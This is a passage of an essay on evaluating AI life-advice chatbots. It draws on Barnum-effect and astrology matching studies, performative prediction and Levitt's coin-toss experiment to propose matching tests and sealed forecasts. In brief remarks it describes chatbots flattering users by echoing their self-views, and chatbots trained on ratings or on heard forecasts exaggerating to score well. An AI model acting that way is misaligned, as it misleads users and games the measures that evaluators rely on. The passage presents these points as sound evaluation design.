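The difference between belief and demand matters to evaluators because a user who believes in a chatbot will still believe in it at home, where the belief may affect what they do, while a participant who is only being polite will stop when the trial ends. If evaluators mistake politeness for belief, they will overestimate how much belief would help ordinary users.

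### How far the findings apply to life advice

The findings on self-reports probably apply best to life advice, because trials of it depend heavily on asking people how things went. Sham AI, like open-label placebos, changed people's answers more readily than it changed objective measurements. Kosch and colleagues also cite an analysis of 130 medical studies that found placebo effects mainly in subjective outcomes. Users' ratings of AI advice are therefore likely to include some effect of the label, although the mouse experiment shows that questionnaires don't always detect one.

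Concluding that belief can't change what happens in people's lives would be riskier. Confidence affects whether someone applies for ten jobs or gives up after two far more than it affects whether they solve an anagram. Villa's card game is more like a job search than the other tasks are, because players decided for themselves how far to go, but its average result was too uncertain to show whether belief matters.

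The sham AIs in these experiments also never gave advice, whereas belief in a life adviser could affect whether people follow what it recommends. There is little evidence on this. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. That result may not hold for a chatbot that knows someone's history and has been encouraging them for weeks.

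None of these experiments lasted longer than a single session. Over several weeks, users might lose faith in poor advice, or their belief might lead to early successes that make them more confident. In Kosch's second experiment, people's ratings of their performance fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale once they had tried the puzzles. But the ratings fell about equally with and without the sham AI, so people still thought it had helped, even after doing 40 puzzles each way. Someone who takes a job because a chatbot recommended it can't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, so experience may correct a mistaken belief even more slowly.

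Experiments with fictitious AI predictions and false genetic results resemble life advice more closely, because they give people information about themselves. Until someone runs a long trial of life advice itself, an evaluator should assume that an AI label could change satisfaction scores by as much as a modest improvement in the advice would. The label's effect on what users do afterward is unknown and may not be zero. Asking all users how much they expect the advice to help, before they act on it, would at least show whether the groups began with different expectations.

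## Testing whether advice fits one person or almost anyone

Asking users to rate the accuracy of a description such as "you avoid conflict" is the easiest test, but because of Barnum acceptance, a high rating may mean only that the description fits nearly everyone. Researchers who tested astrologers had the same problem and developed a better method. It also works for chatbots once the evaluator has dealt with one extra difficulty.

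### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes meeting a nightclub graphologist, who read character from handwriting and offered his clients' agreement as proof that his methods were scientific. Forer thought a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. He tried something similar on 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. He seated the students two places apart, on the pretext of a quiz, so that nobody could see a neighbor's copy.

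Of the 39 students, 34 rated the sketch 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating was 4.3. On average they marked about 10 of its 13 statements as true, and those statements probably were true of them. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic".

The students wrongly credited the questionnaire for this. All but one rated it 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality, although Forer hadn't used their answers to write the sketch. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. A user who says "that chatbot really gets me" may be making the same mistake, crediting the system because a few of its sentences are true.

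Forer's explanation was that almost everyone has almost every trait, in differing strengths. A reader who knows their own doubts well but hardly knows other people's can't tell that a statement about having doubts is true of the whole class. The psychologist Paul Meehl later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research up to then, Dickson and Kelly (1985) object to calling such readers gullible. They think people accept many of these statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with.

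In most studies the review covers, people rated a general (Barnum) description as more accurate if they were told that it had been prepared specifically for them. People also accepted favorable descriptions more readily than unfavorable ones, and they accepted unfavorable ones more readily from someone of high status. Whether the description was a computer printout or handwritten made no clear difference. A chatbot's reply answers the user's own question and is often flattering, and these are the two features with the best support.

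### Invented predictions from an AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, ran an experiment like Forer's with AI as one of the supposed sources. Their 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality, then played a simulated investment game, which gave them reason to think that someone had analyzed their behavior. Each participant then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and randomly gave half the participants favorable ones and half unfavorable ones. They asked everyone to rate how valid, reliable, useful and personalized the predictions were.

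The baseline validity rating for AI was 5.10 on a seven-point scale. This is the statistical model's estimate for a favorable AI prediction read by a woman with a bachelor's degree, not an average across all participants. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 lower (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.93), and those from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favorable ones (0.85 to 1.53), and the researchers found no sign that this difference depended on the source. Making a prediction favorable therefore raised its rating almost twice as much as replacing astrology with AI did.

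Compared with validity, participants rated the AI's predictions 0.23 points higher for personalization, 0.63 lower for usefulness and 0.91 lower for reliability. They apparently found the predictions more personal than dependable, although the predictions used no personal information. Lee (2024), the study's lead author, reports in a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, that favorable predictions scored higher on all four ratings, and calls this a personal validation effect.

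Recruiting skeptical or careful raters may not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues found that people who believed the astrological and personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI's. People with stronger paranormal beliefs, or a better opinion of AI, rated the AI's predictions as more valid. The researchers found no evidence that analytic thinkers were harder to convince, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Careful thought doesn't help much if the rater has no second description to compare with the first.

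The experiment shows that invented predictions can get good ratings, but nobody received a genuine prediction, so it doesn't show whether genuine ones would have been rated higher. The predictions were also about a game, and people might be more critical of what an AI tells them about their marriage.

### Why accuracy ratings can't test accuracy

Even comparing ratings of real and general descriptions can give the wrong answer. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Harris and Greene in which students read feedback based on their personality test results, feedback that reversed those results, and a general description. The students rated the general description as more accurate than the feedback based on their real results. An evaluator who relied on these ratings would have rejected the only text with correct information specific to the student.

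Suppose chatbot A writes ten statements for each user, and each statement is true of 85% of people. Chatbot B writes ten more specific statements, each with a 70% chance of being true of the user but a 20% chance of being true of anyone else. A's users will recognize themselves in 8.5 statements on average and B's users in 7, so A gets better ratings, even though it could have sent everyone the same text. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could end up with one like A.

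Asking users how individual a text is helps a little. Harris and Greene's students rated the general description lowest on this question. But in several other experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, people thought a general description was truer of themselves than of people in general. Users can sometimes notice that a text would fit anyone, especially if the researcher suggests it, but an evaluator can't rely on them to.

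The astrology researcher Geoffrey Dean tested the value of clients' agreement more directly. As Kurtz and Fraknoi (1989) recount in *Belief in the Stars is not a Good Sign*, he reversed the meaning of 22 people's astrological readings, and all 22 said that the reversed readings applied to them. Their agreement with the original readings would therefore have been no evidence that those were accurate. The result doesn't prove that they accepted false descriptions, because if astrology has no validity, the original readings were no truer than the reversed ones.

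Dean and Kelly (2003) tell a similar story in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* about psychologist Ray Hyman, who read palms for money as a teenager. His clients praised his accuracy so highly that he came to believe in palmistry. Then he tried telling people the opposite of what their palms indicated, and they praised him just as much. Until then, experience had only made him more confident, because his only feedback came from satisfied clients.

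### Matching tests and what went wrong with Carlson's

In a matching test, someone has to pick the text written for a given person from among texts written for others. General statements lose their advantage because they make all the texts equally attractive and so can't help anyone choose. In the example above, users choosing among five of chatbot A's texts would be right 20% of the time. If chatbot B's users picked the text with the most true statements, they would be right more than 90% of the time.

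Astrology was a natural subject for such tests. French, Fowler and colleagues (1991) note in *Belief in Astrology* that it has no empirical support, but that most people who have their horoscopes cast find them accurate. The best-known test is Shawn Carlson's, published in *Nature* in 1985. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), an earlier and more detailed version, explains that he designed the test with advice from astrologers. They predicted that people would choose correctly from three options at least half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing.

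In one part, volunteers tried to recognize the description that an astrologer had written from their birth chart, a map of the sky at the time and place they were born. To remove other clues, Carlson had the astrologers write under fixed headings and didn't let them mention the volunteer's age or anything in the chart itself. They also couldn't include advice or predictions, because a volunteer who disagreed with the advice might reject an accurate description. Carlson left out volunteers who strongly disbelieved in astrology and those who had already had a chart drawn up.

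Carlson also gave each set of three descriptions to a control volunteer, who had the same sun sign as the intended reader but was born at least three years earlier or later. None of the three was about the control volunteer. If people chose a description because it was flattering, or because it resembled what magazines say about their sign, the controls would choose the intended reader's description as often as the intended reader did. Of the 83 intended readers, 28 (34%) chose their own description, while 42 of the 94 controls (45%) chose the intended reader's. Carlson attributed the controls' higher score to chance.

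Carlson didn't treat this result as a clear failure for astrology, though it looks like one. He had also shown volunteers their results from the California Personality Inventory, a standard psychological questionnaire, beside two other people's and asked them to pick out their own. Of the volunteers, 25 of 56 (45%) chose correctly, and 21 of 50 controls (42%) chose the same profiles. People were hardly better at recognizing their own profile than strangers were at picking it by accident. Perhaps they couldn't follow the graphs, didn't want to admit to some traits, or didn't know themselves well enough. Volunteers who couldn't recognize a profile based on their own answers might not have recognized an accurate horoscope either.

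In the other part, the astrologers had to match each birth chart to its owner's personality profile, choosing from three. They chose correctly for 40 of 116 charts, or 34%. Carlson considered this strong evidence against astrology because it was far below the 50% his advisers had predicted.

Ertel (2009) disagreed in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*. He objected that randomly chosen profiles could be too similar to tell apart and that the study was too small to detect a weak effect. He also counted how often the astrologers ranked the right profile first or second. They did so 86 times, where guessing would give about 77, and guessing would give 86 or more 5.4% of the time. The astrologers had also rated each profile's fit to the chart from 1 to 10, and the right profiles tended to score slightly higher (p = 0.037).

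Ertel was partly justified in combining first and second choices, because Carlson had planned to do this before seeing the data. But the astrologers' first choices were right almost exactly as often as chance predicts, so nearly all the advantage came from profiles they had ranked second. Ertel calls the scores a replication, although they came from the same astrologers judging the same charts. He concluded that the results don't establish astrology but do make Carlson's verdict untenable. He is right that the test couldn't rule out a small effect. With 40 correct out of 116, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 43%. This range includes chance and modest skill, but not the 50% the astrologers had expected.

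Larger collections of evidence make such a skill seem less likely. Dean and Kelly combined more than 40 studies in which nearly 700 astrologers tried to match charts to people. The average effect was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they suspected even this was too high because studies with negative results were less likely to be published. In ten studies where people tried to pick their own reading, the average was 0.002.

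### What a positive control adds

Carlson included personality profiles as a positive control, a method known to work and used to check whether a test can detect a real effect. His volunteers couldn't recognize their own profiles, so this part of his test might have been unable to detect a real effect.

In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) asked 52 college students to choose between a real and a bogus summary of their personality. One pair of summaries came from computer-generated birth charts and the other from a short questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory. The students identified their real questionnaire summaries more often than chance, but not their real astrological ones. The questionnaire served as a positive control, and its success makes it hard to argue that the students failed to identify their astrological summaries because people can't recognize themselves.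 The students also showed the Barnum effect when they rated the accuracy of both kinds of summary, so the ratings alone would have made astrology look better than it was.

A positive control is only useful if it is about as hard as the real test. People who can recognize a blunt statement such as "you are much more anxious than average" may still miss a subtle but accurate description. The questionnaire results were also based on what the students had said about themselves, so some students may have recognized their own answers rather than their personality. Chatbots have this advantage over astrologers in every conversation, because they work from what the user says rather than from a birth date.

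The largest recent test had many astrologers but no positive control. For *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) worked with six astrologers to design 12 questions. For each question, participants read extensive information about a real person, including a short life story, and tried to pick that person's chart from five options. The four decoys used the person's real birth year, so participants couldn't use age to identify the right chart. All five charts had different sun and moon signs, which partly addressed the complaint that Carlson's options had been too similar.

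The 152 astrologers got 2.49 questions right on average (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.70), compared with 2.4 expected from guessing. None got more than five right. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought afterwards that they had got about ten right, but they averaged 2.2.

Greenberg and Ferretti argue that the materials must have been adequate because the astrologers felt they had done well. This is a weak argument, since the same results show that the astrologers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A positive control would have been more convincing, such as having psychologists try to match the same life stories to the same people's personality-test profiles.

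One result favored the astrologers. At the request of others, the researchers looked separately at the 17 astrologers they could confirm were professionals, who averaged 3.29 correct answers (p = 0.003). The researchers warn that they ran this analysis afterwards and that the group was small. Another problem is that all 17 answered questions about the same 12 people. If professionals share a habit, such as linking certain jobs with certain signs, and it happens to give the right answer for two or three of the 12, they will all appear skilled. Adding more people to match would fix this, but adding more astrologers wouldn't. An evaluator of AI advice likewise needs descriptions of many different users, and can't make up for having only a few by hiring more judges.

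### A matching test for an AI adviser

The following procedure borrows from these studies.

1. State the claim and the passing score before collecting data. A suitable claim is "the chatbot's description of a user fits that user better than its descriptions of similar users do."
2. Recruit people who haven't discussed themselves with the chatbot before. In *The effect of horoscopes on women's relationships*, Blackmore and Seebold (2001) review evidence that people who know what their sun sign is supposed to mean describe themselves accordingly. A user who has heard from a chatbot for months that they avoid conflict may likewise have come to believe it, and would then choose whichever text mentions it.
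3. Have the chatbot write a description of each user, with the same headings and about the same length. Leave out advice and forecasts, which need tests of their own.
4. Remove names, places and other details that would identify the user.
5. Put users into groups of five who are similar in age, occupation and the kind of problem they have. Give all five members the same five texts in random order, without saying who wrote them or for whom.
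6. Ask each user to choose the text that fits them best. Separately, ask someone who knows the user well to make the same choice for them.
7. Repeat the exercise with a positive control, such as personality-test results written up in the same style and at the same length.

The groups of five in step 5 do the work of Carlson's control volunteers. Some texts will be more appealing than others, and a flattering one might attract three of the five users. But only one of those choices can be correct, and the other two users will have missed their own text. Suppose the texts contain nothing specific to their owners, and that users choose them with probabilities q₁ to q₅, which add up to 1. The expected number of correct choices in the group is then

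q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 1.

So the success rate expected by chance stays at one in five, no matter how popular some texts are. This wouldn't be true if the evaluator compared each chatbot text with four dull ones written by somebody else.

If 100 users guessed, they would make 20 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. They would make 27 or more about 5.6% of the time, and 28 or more about 3.4% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs at least 28 correct choices to reject guessing at the one-sided 5% level, which limits the risk of passing a chatbot whose texts contain nothing specific to their readers to at most 5%.

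Passing at that level is a modest achievement. Suppose some users really recognize their text and the rest guess. Then

correct choices = number who recognize it + one fifth of the rest.

A score of 28 out of 100 is consistent with 10 users recognizing their description and 18 of the other 90 guessing correctly. If half of all users recognized theirs, the score would be about 60. Evaluators should therefore report the score and its margin of error, not just whether the result was significant. For 28 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 37%.

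A chatbot can also fail this test even if its descriptions are partly personal. If the true rate of correct choices were 30%, a test with 100 users would reach the passing score of 28 only about 70% of the time. If the true rate were 25%, the chatbot would pass only about 28% of the time. A score of 24 therefore shows that the descriptions aren't highly distinctive, but they may still contain something personal. If users also fail to recognize the positive control, the evaluator should fix the test before drawing conclusions about the chatbot.

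What a pass means depends on the decoys. If a 22-year-old student has to choose between a text about a young person starting out and four about people near retirement, the chatbot's text can pass by reflecting only the student's age. If the decoys were written for other students of the same age, the text has to reflect something more individual. Ertel's complaint about similar profiles applies here, since very similar decoys make the task harder for everyone. The evaluator could use both kinds. If a chatbot passes only with the easy decoys, its advice reflects the type of person the user is, but not much about the individual.

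### When the chatbot only repeats what it was told

A chatbot can get a perfect score on this test without any insight. Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse, that her sister has stopped speaking to her and that she has turned down two promotions. The chatbot replies that she is a caring person who is hurting over a family rift and is reluctant to take charge. She and her best friend will both pick that text out of any five, even though the chatbot has only repeated what she told it.

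Fortune-tellers have long relied on this. Dean and Kelly cite a woman with a doctorate in psychology who was amazed when an astrologer told her things he "could not possibly have known". When she analyzed a tape of the session, she found she had given him the cue every time. A chatbot's user can check the transcript the same way, but few will reread a long conversation to see where each idea came from. Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users makes the problem worse, because people easily recognize themselves in a text that repeats their own view of themselves, even if that view is wrong.

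The evaluator should have two people compare each text with the user's messages and mark every statement that the messages make or plainly imply, including those without names or places, such as "reluctant to take charge." They should then delete those statements from all the texts, including the decoys, and trim the texts to the same length. They should also rewrite what is left in neutral language, because chatbots may pick up a user's favorite expressions. If nothing is left, the chatbot was only summarizing the user's messages.

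The evaluator can also measure how often users recognize a description that only repeats what they wrote. A second AI system summarizes each user's messages without adding anything, and the evaluator runs the matching test on the summaries. If 70 of 100 users recognize their summary and 72 recognize the chatbot's unedited description, the chatbot has added almost nothing that users can recognize.

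The statements that remain after the editing are inferences, and users may accept them for the same reasons that Forer's students accepted their personality descriptions. A stricter test is to ask the chatbot about facts it was never given. Before the conversation, each user answers 20 yes-or-no questions about their life, such as whether they have ever quit a job without having another, or whether they are usually the first to try to make up after an argument. The user then discusses their problem with the chatbot without mentioning these topics. The chatbot then answers the same questions about the user, and the evaluator checks its answers against the user's.

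The percentage of correct answers doesn't show how well a chatbot's answers fit the individual, because some facts are true of most people. If 80% of users make the first move after an argument, a chatbot can be right 80% of the time by saying this to everyone. The evaluator can again compare each user with others. Suppose the chatbot's answers are right 70% of the time for the users they are about. The evaluator then scores each set of answers against the facts about the other four people in the user's group, and finds that they are right 66% of the time. Most of the chatbot's accuracy came from what is typical of similar people, and only four percentage points came from what is specific to the individual. With enough users, the evaluator can test whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

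The user's own answers shouldn't be the only standard. People may not know how they behave in an argument, or may prefer not to say. Reading a description of themselves can also change their answers. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and love of change, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who were called high rated themselves higher on these traits. Evaluators should therefore collect the answers before anyone reads the chatbot's text.

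They should also ask two people who know the user well, with the user's permission, to answer the same questions separately and without seeing the conversation. The questions should preferably be about things these friends have witnessed, since friends can be wrong too, especially about events they have only heard the user describe. Their answers can also provide a positive control. If the two friends' answers match each other no better than they match those of other users' friends, the questions are too vague or too private for this test, and a chatbot's failure on them isn't evidence that it lacks insight. But if the friends clearly agree and the chatbot does no better for its own user than for strangers, it has learned nothing about these parts of the user's life beyond what it was told.

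## Testing forecasts and recommendations that change what happens

A chatbot's forecast about whether a user will quit her job this year can affect whether she does, if she hears it, whereas a guess about whether she has ever quit a job can't change the answer. A user who reads that she will probably quit may start looking at job advertisements, turn down a long project and let her manager notice that she might leave. If she then resigns, the forecast was correct, but nobody can tell whether it helped to cause her resignation or she would have resigned anyway.

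### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) described a sound bank that fails within days because depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. People respond to predictions about themselves, whereas Halley's comet keeps the same orbit whatever anyone predicts about its return. Merton warned of a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumor can cite the bank's collapse as proof that the rumor was right.

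A forecast about one person rarely fits this definition exactly, because a forecast of a 70% chance of quitting isn't simply false. An evaluator can call a forecast self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people heard it.

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. Likewise, a couple told by a chatbot that they will probably separate might go to counseling and stay together. The forecast would count as a miss even if it was accurate when made and helped the couple. Sometimes prevention is the purpose of a forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict disease partly to prevent it.

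Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem into mathematical form. One of their examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning usually assumes that people and their outcomes come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people use a model with settings θ. They call a model performatively stable if no other settings would have predicted better in the world that the model itself produced:

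θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Here Z is a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A stable model can still be a poor guide to what would have happened without it. For a single event, let q(p) be the share of similar users who quit after hearing a forecast of p, and let q₀ be the share who quit after hearing none. A forecast is accurate only for the world it creates if

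q(p) = p, but q₀ ≠ p.

Suppose 60% of restless employees quit if they hear no forecast, and hearing one raises that rate by 3 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%. If a chatbot tells them that 60% will quit, 63% do. If its developer then raises the forecast to 63%, nearly 64% quit. Further updates settle at 64.3%, where the forecast matches the result. That forecast is accurate for employees who hear it but about four points too high for those who don't.

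Checking more forecasts that users have heard won't necessarily reveal whether the forecasts affected the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stability, meaning that a model is optimal for the data its own use produces, can be "a vacuous guarantee of performance". The evaluator also needs results from people who haven't heard their forecasts.

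### Sealing the forecasts and disclosing half

A sealed forecast is a dated prediction that the evaluator stores before the outcome and withholds from the person it concerns. Sealing every forecast would be enough to test how well the AI predicts outcomes. Disclosing a random half of the forecasts also shows how hearing a forecast affects people.

1. Define an event with a deadline that someone other than the user can verify, such as "no longer works for her current employer on December 1, 2027". Employment records are better evidence than the user's memory, which hindsight can distort.
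2. Have the chatbot interview each user without commenting on the answers. Sympathy about a bad manager could reveal the forecast to people who aren't supposed to hear it.
3. Get a probability from the chatbot, out of the user's sight, and ask the user for her own estimate.
4. Date the forecasts and give them to someone with no stake in the result. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered a forecast.
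5. Pick half the users at random and tell them their forecasts in the product's usual wording. The others agree beforehand to wait until after the deadline.
6. After the deadline, have someone who knows neither the forecasts nor the groups find out what happened to every user, including those who stopped replying.
7. Score each half separately, and compare the chatbot's scores with those of simpler forecasts. These should include the base rate (how often the event happens to similar people), the user's own estimate and a statistical model that uses a few facts, such as age and time in the job.

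A standard measure for step 7 is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For each user, the evaluator takes the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose the chatbot forecasts a 70% chance of quitting for every user. Each user who quits adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total, and each one who stays adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Of the users who heard the forecast, 70% quit, so their average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Of those who didn't hear it, 50% quit, so their average is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29.

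| Forecast for every user | Score among users who heard the chatbot's forecast | Score among users who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: 70% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Constant: 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chatbot's forecasts were more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% among users who heard them, but less accurate among the half who didn't. Hearing the forecast raised the quitting rate by 20 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the users who heard it would miss this effect and conclude that the chatbot could predict what people would do.

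If a share q of users quit and everyone has the same forecast p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the true rate, and the second is the penalty for getting the rate wrong. The formula also shows why forecasts that users have heard are a bad training target: rewarding a chatbot for good scores on them would reward it for exaggerating. Among the restless employees, a forecast of 64.3% scores 0.230. If the chatbot told them 75% instead, only 67.5% would quit, yet the score would improve to 0.225. The exaggerated forecast pushes the quitting rate further from 50%, which makes people easier to predict.

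### How predictable lives are

Even an excellent forecaster may beat the base rate only slightly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers used data collected from birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

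The usual measure in this research is R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. For yes-or-no events,

R² = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ base rate's Brier score).

The best R² for school grades in the Challenge was 0.19. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why it wasn't higher, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). One girl's father had died after the researchers collected the data, and her mother had become depressed. A boy at an online school had spent a term taking his lessons in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, although the best model had predicted 3.15. No model could have had data on these events, just as a chatbot can't have information about a bereavement that happens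 the year after a conversation.

The six outcomes weren't unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the method they selected did no better than predicting the average. They also measured skill, a weather forecasting term for a model's advantage over a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Their rule used one fact about each family, and the median advantage was 0.01 in R². These results come from half of the sample because the researchers have set the rest aside for a final check.

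Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist, so a chatbot that predicted "you will still be married next year" would usually be right without any insight. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Outcomes for adults who ask for advice may therefore be somewhat more predictable than the headline figure suggests, especially over months rather than six years.

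Language models have had mixed results. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Entries received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed births and false alarms. Using records covering the whole population, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57 and a conventional model built from decision trees scored 0.59.

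In the competition's smaller survey, the best model scored 0.76. A model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, and only 38% of the entries beat it. An AI that has heard a user's plans should therefore have to predict better than a forecast based on those plans alone. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that even a perfect model of the survey data would score about 0.86 to 0.94.

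Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LifeSentence*, where they trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted the type of a person's next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Some of these events are easy to predict, however. For example, the next recorded event after starting military service is almost always finishing it. The model's predictions of when a particular event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average, which is too imprecise for a forecast such as "you will leave within a year".

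Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, found that short essays 11-year-olds had written about their aspirations predicted how far they would go in education about as well as teachers' assessments did. Essays, assessments and genetic data together explained 38% of the differences in educational attainment. But more information about a person doesn't always improve predictions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models that imitated how particular people would respond. The models were 74.8% accurate with extensive personal data and 74.6% accurate with demographics alone, compared with 62.9% for random answers. The personal data did make the models better at capturing how people differed from one another, though the correlation remained modest.

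These studies tested predictions on people who hadn't heard them, so they are the right guide to how well sealed forecasts might do. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 may do better than the models in these studies, but an evaluator should still plan to detect a small advantage over the base rate. Suppose half of all users quit, and a chatbot correctly gives half of them a 60% chance of quitting and the rest a 40% chance. Its Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone the base rate of 50%, and its R² is 0.04. The evaluator would need about 750 users with sealed forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

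### Why recommendations are harder to score

A sealed forecast about quitting is easy to score once the deadline has passed. The recommendation "quit" is harder to score because that requires comparing two futures, and only one happens. Comparing users who followed the recommendation with users who didn't is a poor substitute, because people who quit may have had better offers, more savings or worse managers than those who stayed. Any of these could explain why they are happier or unhappier later.

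Levitt's coin-toss experiment avoided this problem by randomly giving similar people different recommendations. He launched a website for it in January 2013 and publicized it through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, Reddit and newspaper articles. About 165,000 people visited in a year. Participants chose a question, rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. Among the important questions, the most popular were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to break up with a partner (1,686). If the coin favored a change, the site encouraged people to make it within two months. Otherwise, it told them to leave things as they were for at least two months.

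Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. The second number is lower partly because the study ended before some of the later surveys were due. At two months, half of the people whose coin toss came up in favor of a change had made it, compared with a quarter of those whose toss came up against. For important decisions, the toss changed the choices of about 11 people in 100. For quitting a job, it changed the choices of about 6 in 100.

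To estimate how a change affected happiness, Levitt compared everyone whose coin said "change" with everyone whose coin said "don't", whatever they did afterwards. He then divided by the coin's influence on their decisions:

effect of a change = difference in average happiness between the two coin groups ÷ difference in the share who made a change.

For important decisions at six months, the two coin groups differed by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the whole difference came from the extra 11 people in 100 who made a change, those people gained an average of about 2.2 points.

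| Decisions | Months after toss | Happiness gap between people who made a change and people who didn't | Effect of a change, estimated from the coin (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 2 | 0.78 | 0.55 (−0.42 to 1.52) |
| Important | 6 | 1.01 | 2.15 (0.88 to 3.43) |
| Less important | 2 | 0.21 | −0.07 (−0.31 to 0.16) |
| Less important | 6 | 0.19 | −0.08 (−0.46 to 0.30) |

People who made less important changes were happier than those who didn't, but the coin-toss results provide no evidence that the changes made them happier. For important decisions, the coin-toss results at six months suggest a bigger benefit than simply comparing people who made a change with those who didn't. The estimates for individual questions are too uncertain to take literally. Quitting a job appeared to add 5.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, with an interval from about 0.7 to 9.7, but the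 largest possible gain on that scale is nine points.

The calculation also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If being told to make a change also made people more hopeful, including those who didn't make one, the estimate would be too high. Because the formula divides by 0.11, a direct boost to happiness of 0.1 points would add about 0.9 points to the estimated effect.

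Missing replies are another weakness. Levitt calculated that by six months they could account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. They would matter most for the happiness results if happy people were especially likely to reply when the coin had favored a change. He found no sign of this for important decisions, but he could check only a few hundred people whose friends had also replied.

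Some people also seem to have said they followed the coin when they hadn't. At two months, 61% said they had followed it on an important decision, but the figure based on their friends' answers was 57%. This error would make the benefit of a change look smaller, because it inflates the number Levitt divided by.

### Using a coin to test an AI's recommendations

An evaluator could combine Levitt's method with sealing the AI's recommendation. The evaluator should admit only undecided users for whom both options are reasonable, which excludes anyone deciding whether to leave a violent partner. Users describe their dilemma to the AI, which records "change" or "stay" without telling them. They then toss a virtual coin, knowing it is a coin, and the site encourages them to follow the result. Months later, the evaluator checks whether users fared better when the coin matched the AI's sealed recommendation.

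That comparison can make an AI look insightful even if it chooses its recommendations at random. Suppose that being told to make a change adds three points, on a 100-point scale of life satisfaction, for every undecided user, and that the AI recommends change to a random 80% of them. Those users score three points higher when the coin agrees with the AI. The other 20% score three points lower when it agrees, because the coin then tells them not to change. The average advantage of agreement is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points.

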